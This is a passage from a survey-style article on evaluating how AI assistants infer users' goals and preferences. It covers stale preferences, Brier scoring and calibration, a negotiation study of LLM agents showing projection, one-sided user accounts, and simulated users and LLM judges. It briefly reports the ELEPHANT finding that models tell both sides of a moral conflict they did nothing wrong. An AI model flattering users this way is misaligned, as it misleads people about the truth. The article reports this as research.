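The main results don't show that outdated preferences caused most of the errors. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so much of the difficulty must have had other causes.

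A smaller test with newer models provides stronger evidence that they miss implied changes. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues kept only the relevant conversations, then added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

| Model | Full history | Relevant conversations only | With the change stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 27.0% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5% | 58.0% | 69.0% |

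The added sentence helped but removing the irrelevant conversations didn't, which suggests that the models had failed to infer the change from the event, rather than simply failing to find the right passage. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three human annotators chose the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

Searching a user's history is a poor remedy because a conversation about a new job may share no words with a later question about advice. When Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 only the ten passages that a search tool ranked most relevant, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 40–42%.

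*STALE* (2026) also tests whether agents notice that later information has made an old memory invalid. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that *STALE* does not test whether agents avoid acting on that memory.

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and see a change where there is none. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), about 10% of the simulated users have preferences that never change, which makes it possible to catch an assistant that updates too readily. *PairPref* (2026) covers preferences that still hold but don't suit the occasion. For example, a user who loves spicy food may want something mild when ordering for a child. The assistant should then order the mild dish without deleting "likes spicy food" from its records. The benchmark pairs a situation where the assistant should use a preference with one where it should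 ignore it, so an assistant that always uses the preference scores no better than one that never does.

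## Testing whether inferred goals are right

A café customer asks for "something hot", the waiter brings coffee, and the customer drinks it. The waiter may have guessed correctly, or the customer may have wanted tea and been too polite to object, or had no preference until the cup arrived. Nobody can observe the goal itself, so researchers compare the guess with a proxy, usually a goal the experimenter assigned, the judgments of people who watched, the user's own report, or success on the task.

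### Stand-ins for the true goal

An experimenter who assigns the goal has an exact answer to check inferences against. The flight-booking game worked this way, as do most tests with simulated users. But telling someone to want something doesn't guarantee that they will pursue it. A participant may misread the instructions, and a language model may drop its role. If a simulated customer is supposed to want tea but orders coffee by mistake, the test will mark even a waiter who understood the order as wrong. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), in which language models play both user and assistant, guards against this by checking whether the simulated users stay in their role and regenerating conversations if necessary. Assigned goals are also clearer than most real ones, because someone had to write them down.

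Comparing a model's inferences with human observers' judgments is a natural way to test a theory of how people infer goals, but a less reliable way to test whether the inferences are correct, because people and the model can agree and both be wrong. In Block Words, people often stuck with a wrong word after misleading early moves, so a model could match them better by making the same mistake.

High correlation with people's judgments doesn't show that a model is as confident as they are. Suppose people give the four gems probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24. The correlation is 1, although people strongly favor the first gem and the model gives it only slightly more probability than the others.

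Some tests have no right answer. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) gives language models ambiguous social situations in which nobody knows the true motive. The grader splits each reply into separate explanations ("busy or dislikes you" counts as two) and classifies each one. This can show which explanations a model prefers and how firmly it commits to them, but not how often it is right.

Users can report goals that nobody assigned, including details no observer would guess. But users asked before the conversation may not have decided what they want yet, and users asked afterwards may describe a goal that fits whatever they received. Satisfaction ratings are even weaker evidence, because a user can be happy with a restaurant without knowing that the assistant failed to find a better one.

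Success on a task is often easy to check, but an assistant can succeed without knowing the goal. A robot that unlocks a door leading to two gems helps the person whichever gem they want. An assistant can also infer the goal correctly and still fail because it plans badly. To account for this, IntentFlux also gives the model each task in a single message, which shows how well it does when it doesn't have to piece the request together.

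Correctly predicting what someone will do also doesn't prove that their goals were inferred correctly. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, the best models predicted players' actions in a simple game almost as accurately as people did. But people reasoned about the players' motives, while the models failed to recognise statistical patterns in the play.

For this reason, Mirakhor argues that researchers should measure reasoning about hidden mental states directly instead of relying on outcomes. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests agents that schedule meetings and buy products for a user, separately scores the value the agent obtained and the care it took. In an earlier simulated marketplace, Microsoft found that agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time, which a test that counted only completed purchases would have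 missed.

### Measuring accuracy and confidence

Once researchers have chosen a stand-in, they need to score the guesses. The simplest score is the probability the observer gave to the true goal, but an observer can raise this score by exaggerating its confidence. For example, suppose an observer has good reason to give blue a probability of 0.7 and yellow 0.3. If it reports those figures, its average score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it claims to be certain of blue every time, its average score rises to 0.70.

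The *Brier score* doesn't have this problem. For each goal, take the probability the observer gave it and subtract 1 if the goal is the true one or 0 if it isn't. Then square the results and add them up:

Brier score = Σ (P(g) − truth(g))²

Lower is better. The honest observer above averages 0.42, while the one that always claims to be certain averages 0.60.

Some researchers divide the sum by the number of goals. The table shows both versions for four observers when the true goal is the blue gem.

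| Probabilities for blue, yellow, red, green | Probability on true goal | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.5, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The two middle observers gave the true goal the same probability, but the one that put all its remaining probability on a single wrong goal gets a worse Brier score.

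A uniform guess over four options scores 0.75 if the score is a sum and 0.19 if it is an average, so readers need to know which version a study used. Ying and colleagues print the formula for the sum in their gem study. But they report a score of 0.19 for the model when it gave each gem a probability of 0.25, so their results must be averages. Anyone who compared that 0.19 with a 0.75 from a study that reports sums would wrongly conclude that one observer was much better than the other.

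The average also makes long lists of goals look easy. With ten goals, a uniform guess scores 0.09, which looks better than 0.19 even though the observer knows no more. The sum is 0.90, and it at least rises as the list gets longer, as it should.

Combining people's answers before scoring them can make the group look more accurate than its members. If one person is certain of blue, another is certain of yellow, and one of them is right, their scores are 0 and 2, an average of 1, where lower is better. Their combined answer, half blue and half yellow, scores 0.5. Ying and colleagues scored "the average human" this way, so their figures probably overstate how accurate a typical participant was.

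An observer can be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its guesses prove right, without being useful. For example, if four goals are equally common, an observer that always gives each a probability of 25% is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing from the messages.

Measuring calibration also takes many cases. With 20 guesses made with 70% confidence, a perfectly calibrated observer could easily be right 10 to 18 times. A study with 20 scenarios therefore can't distinguish a well-calibrated observer from a moderately overconfident one.

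When evidence arrives gradually, researchers may also record when the observer makes its first correct guess and its last wrong one. Suppose the goal is the blue gem, and over ten steps the observer guesses yellow, blue, yellow, yellow and then blue every time. Its first correct guess is at step 2 and its last wrong guess is at step 4. An early first correct guess means little by itself, because an observer that tries each gem in turn will find the right one by step 4 without learning anything. The last wrong guess is a better sign of when the observer settled on an answer, although a single late mistake can change it a lot. Some sessions have no first correct guess because the observer never finds the goal, and leaving them out makes the method look faster than it is.

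### A negotiation with exact answers

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which they knew exactly what each speaker wanted and how good each result was. Pairs of language model agents negotiated a job offer or a supplier contract. They had to settle five issues, each with five possible outcomes. Each agent had a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it.

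Two of the issues mattered more to one side than the other, so the agents could trade them. Both sides cared equally about a third issue but wanted opposite outcomes. They wanted the same outcome on a fourth, as when an employer and a new employee both want an early start date. The fifth mattered little to either side.

There were only 3,125 possible deals, so Li and colleagues could calculate the value of every one. They could therefore tell whether a deal was *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

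They ran each of 40 scenarios four times, varying which of two model families played which side and whether the agents were told to be honest or allowed to mislead. Of the 160 negotiations, 154 ended in agreement. The table compares those deals with the average of all the deals both sides would have accepted.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
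| Possible joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best outcome on the issue where both sides agreed | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents recovered a little more value than chance, but only one of the 154 deals was Pareto optimal. They also did no better than chance on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing and only had to notice that they agreed. Human negotiators often miss shared interests too, because they assume that the other side's interests oppose theirs. Deception doesn't explain much of the loss. The loss was 19.5% when the agents were told to be honest and 21.6% when they could mislead, and that difference could be due to chance.

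The conversations were polite and cooperative, and nearly always ended in a deal. A user reading one would have little reason to suspect that the agent had missed an easy gain. Li and colleagues conclude that reading transcripts, or asking a language model whether they look realistic, can't show whether agents understand each other.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what the agents had failed to understand, Li and colleagues gave a language model fixed transcripts and asked it what the other side wanted. Reading from one negotiator's perspective, the model correctly named the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was right only 36.9% of the time about which issue both sides agreed on.

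Some of the reader's errors may be unavoidable, because it can't recover a priority that the partner never revealed. The study doesn't estimate how well a person or an ideal reader would do with the same transcripts, so 51.2% could be close to the best possible result or far below it.

The study's *counterfactual probes* avoid this difficulty. Each probe changes at most one detail and keeps the evidence about the partner's goals the same, so a reader that relies only on that evidence should give the same answer. The study used 2,880 probes, including those that changed nothing.

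| What the reader received | Partner's top priority correct |
|---|---|
| An outsider's role, with the partner's priorities as its own | 66.6% |
| An outsider's role, with the reverse priorities | 51.6% |
| Partner's messages, reworded to sound assertive | 52.5% |
| Partner's messages, reworded to sound accommodating | 47.2% |
| Partner described as senior | 52.8% |
| Partner described as junior | 52.8% |

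Changing the reader's own priorities had about three times as much effect as changing the partner's tone, and seniority made no difference to accuracy. Li and colleagues call the main effect *projection*, meaning that when the evidence is unclear, the reader assumes the partner shares its priorities. A reader whose priorities happen to match the partner's will then be right without having inferred anything from the messages. Tests in which the characters want similar things will therefore overstate how well a model understands them.

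Projection can be rational. Someone who has never negotiated a supplier contract might reasonably use their own priorities as a clue to which issues tend to matter. A reader's own priorities should have no effect on its inferences only if it already knows what priorities to expect. Still, a reader that relies on its own priorities this much is a poor judge of a partner who wants something different.

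The reader also gave a confidence rating with each report. Across the 2,560 reports about what the partner wanted, its average confidence (about 53%) was close to the share of reports in which it named the right top priority (about 54%). But its confidence was barely higher when it was right (53.7%) than when it was wrong (52.0%), so an assistant could hardly use it to decide when to ask a question.

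The final probes were questions about what the partner believed the reader's own priorities were. The answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents followed the conversation much better than they understood the preferences behind it. But a single language model answered every probe for both sides, so some of the matches may instead reflect its tendency to give similar answers. Repeating the probes with a different model on each side would help separate these explanations.

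The study offers only weak evidence that better inferences lead to better deals. Pairs with above-average accuracy got the best outcome on the shared issue more often than other pairs (26.7% vs. 18.8%), but they lost nearly as much value overall. Li and colleagues measured accuracy after the negotiations and didn't vary it, so they don't claim that it caused the difference.

### Hearing only one side

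People often ask an assistant about someone else's goals, for example when they want to understand why a colleague criticised them. The user's account is then the assistant's only information about the colleague's behaviour.

Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, which Zorik Gekhman and Amir Taubenfeld published in November 2026, uses a simulation to test whether an assistant infers motives correctly. One agent has a hidden motive and interacts with several others, including one that represents the user. The simulated user then tells an assistant what happened, and the assistant has to infer the motive. The researchers assigned the motive, so they can check the answer.

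The Chinese news outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), in *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), reports that 12 language models were clearly more accurate when they could observe events directly than when they relied on the user's account. Their accuracy fell further when that account was biased, and they sometimes endorsed suspicions that had no basis. They also often needed more detail than people did to reach the right answer. Phoenix gives no figures for these effects, so its article shows only their direction.

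A one-sided account adds a step to the inference. The assistant has to consider what might have happened and how this user would describe it:

P(motive | account) ∝ P(motive) × Σ P(account | events, user) × P(events | motive)

The sum includes everything that might have happened. For example, suppose 20% of critical colleagues want to undermine the user and the rest want to help. Those who want to undermine the user are harsh 80% of the time, and those who want to help are harsh 20% of the time. Someone who sees harsh criticism should then assign a 50% probability to the colleague wanting to undermine the user.

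Now suppose the assistant hears about the criticism from an anxious user, who always describes harsh criticism as harsh but also describes gentle criticism that way half the time. The user's report of harsh criticism should raise the probability of undermining only to 27%, but an assistant that assumes the report is accurate will say 50%.

More conversation can make this worse. If the user repeats the complaint twice and the assistant treats each repetition as a separate event, the probability it assigns to undermining rises from 50% to 80% and then to 94%, although it has learned nothing new. Phoenix reports that extra turns didn't always help in Google's tests, and that models tended to stay consistent with what they had already said, which could strengthen an early mistake. Asking for the colleague's exact words would be more useful than asking whether the colleague was harsh, because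 the user's answer would depend less on interpretation.

Some of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable, since any summary leaves things out and even an ideal assistant would do worse with a retold story than with the events themselves. Endorsing baseless suspicions is more clearly a fault. The grading rules in *Reading Too Much Into It?* treat a user's messages as evidence of the user's own feelings and beliefs, but not as proof of the other person's intentions.

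A model may tend to agree with the user regardless of who is right. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies *social sycophancy*, in which a model goes too far to protect the user's desired self-image. When the study presented moral conflicts from either side, in 48% of cases models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. Users might well rate both answers highly, which is another reason to be wary of using satisfaction as a proxy for truth.

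### Simulated users and language-model judges

Google's simulated users have a bias that the researchers can adjust to make them more confident or less secure. Simulation also lets researchers run thousands of conversations cheaply and know what each user is supposed to want. The results apply to people only if the simulated users behave like people in the ways that matter for the test.

A test with a simulated user can mislead if the user and the assistant share habits of wording. A simulated user who wants a quiet restaurant might ask for "somewhere nice", and an assistant built on the same model might correctly take "nice" to mean quiet. A human user could mean good food or a view. The assistant's success would then come from a shared convention that human users don't follow. Pairing different models reduces this risk, although models trained on similar data may still share habits.

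Simulated users also tend to follow the plan too closely, as they did in the tests of BALI and CLIPS, so such tests can't show how an assistant handles a speaker who doesn't fit its model.

Direct comparisons suggest that simulated users are too informative. The tuned models that played travellers for Kang and colleagues revealed their preferences much faster than people did. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found a similar problem when language models played people asking an assistant about the board game Othello. Giving the models 14 examples of human messages raised their stylistic similarity to people from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But the models still mentioned exact board positions more often than people did, and fewer of their messages had a single purpose, such as asking a question. An assistant would therefore find it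 easier to work out what the simulated players wanted.

The simulation did reproduce some human patterns. Asking for a solution made the assistant much more likely to give the correct answer, as it did with real participants. A simulated user can therefore be good enough to study some questions, even if it is misleading on others.

Simulated users may also differ from real ones in how varied they are and how easily they are persuaded. Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *HugAgent*, argue that language models reproduce the consensus of a population and often lose individual ways of reasoning. An assistant that guesses the most typical goal would therefore do better with simulated users than with real ones. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, models predicted how much advice with a hidden motive had changed real users' beliefs in 1,035 conversations. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes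 at only 0.3 to 0.5 and were consistently too low. If simulated users are as hard to persuade as these models predicted real users would be, a simulation will underestimate how much an assistant's suggestions change what real users want.

Technical faults can also look like human behaviour. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* limited each user message to 512 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash used most of those tokens on hidden reasoning, which cut off most of its visible messages, so the researchers excluded it from the user's role. If they hadn't checked, they might have mistaken the fragments for a terse user's messages.

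These problems can bias results in different directions. Researchers often tell simulated users to hold back their preferences, which may make them less forthcoming than a real customer who wants to finish quickly. Comparisons between two methods should be more reliable than absolute success rates, since both methods face the same users. But an assistant that asks many questions may gain an unfair advantage if simulated users answer every question patiently and fully. A smaller test with people can check whether the ranking holds, as it did for M R and colleagues' question-asking model.

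Language models also often grade the results. A judge given the assigned goal can compare it with the outcome, but one given only the conversation may make the same mistakes about the user as the assistant. Judges may also favor certain kinds of answers. For example, GOOD's judge rated one version of the method far above another on household tasks, although people saw little difference.

High agreement with people isn't enough to show that a judge works. If people rate 90 of 100 answers as good and the judge approves all 100, it agrees with them 90% of the time but misses all 10 bad ones. A useful check measures how many bad answers the judge caught and how many good ones it rejected.

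### Judging a claimed result

1. Find out what the study treats as the true goal and how that could differ from what the speaker wanted.
2. Check whether the observer chose from a short list or had to come up with the goal.
3. Compare the score with that of an uninformed guess and, if possible, with how well people did using the same information.
4. For a Brier score, check whether it is a sum or an average and how many goals there were.
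5. Look at the observer's confidence when it was right and when it was wrong, as well as its average calibration.
6. See whether the answer changes when the evidence stays the same, for example when only the observer's own preferences change.
7. Check whether the same model played the user, the assistant or the judge.
8. Look for a test with real people, preferably pursuing goals of their own.
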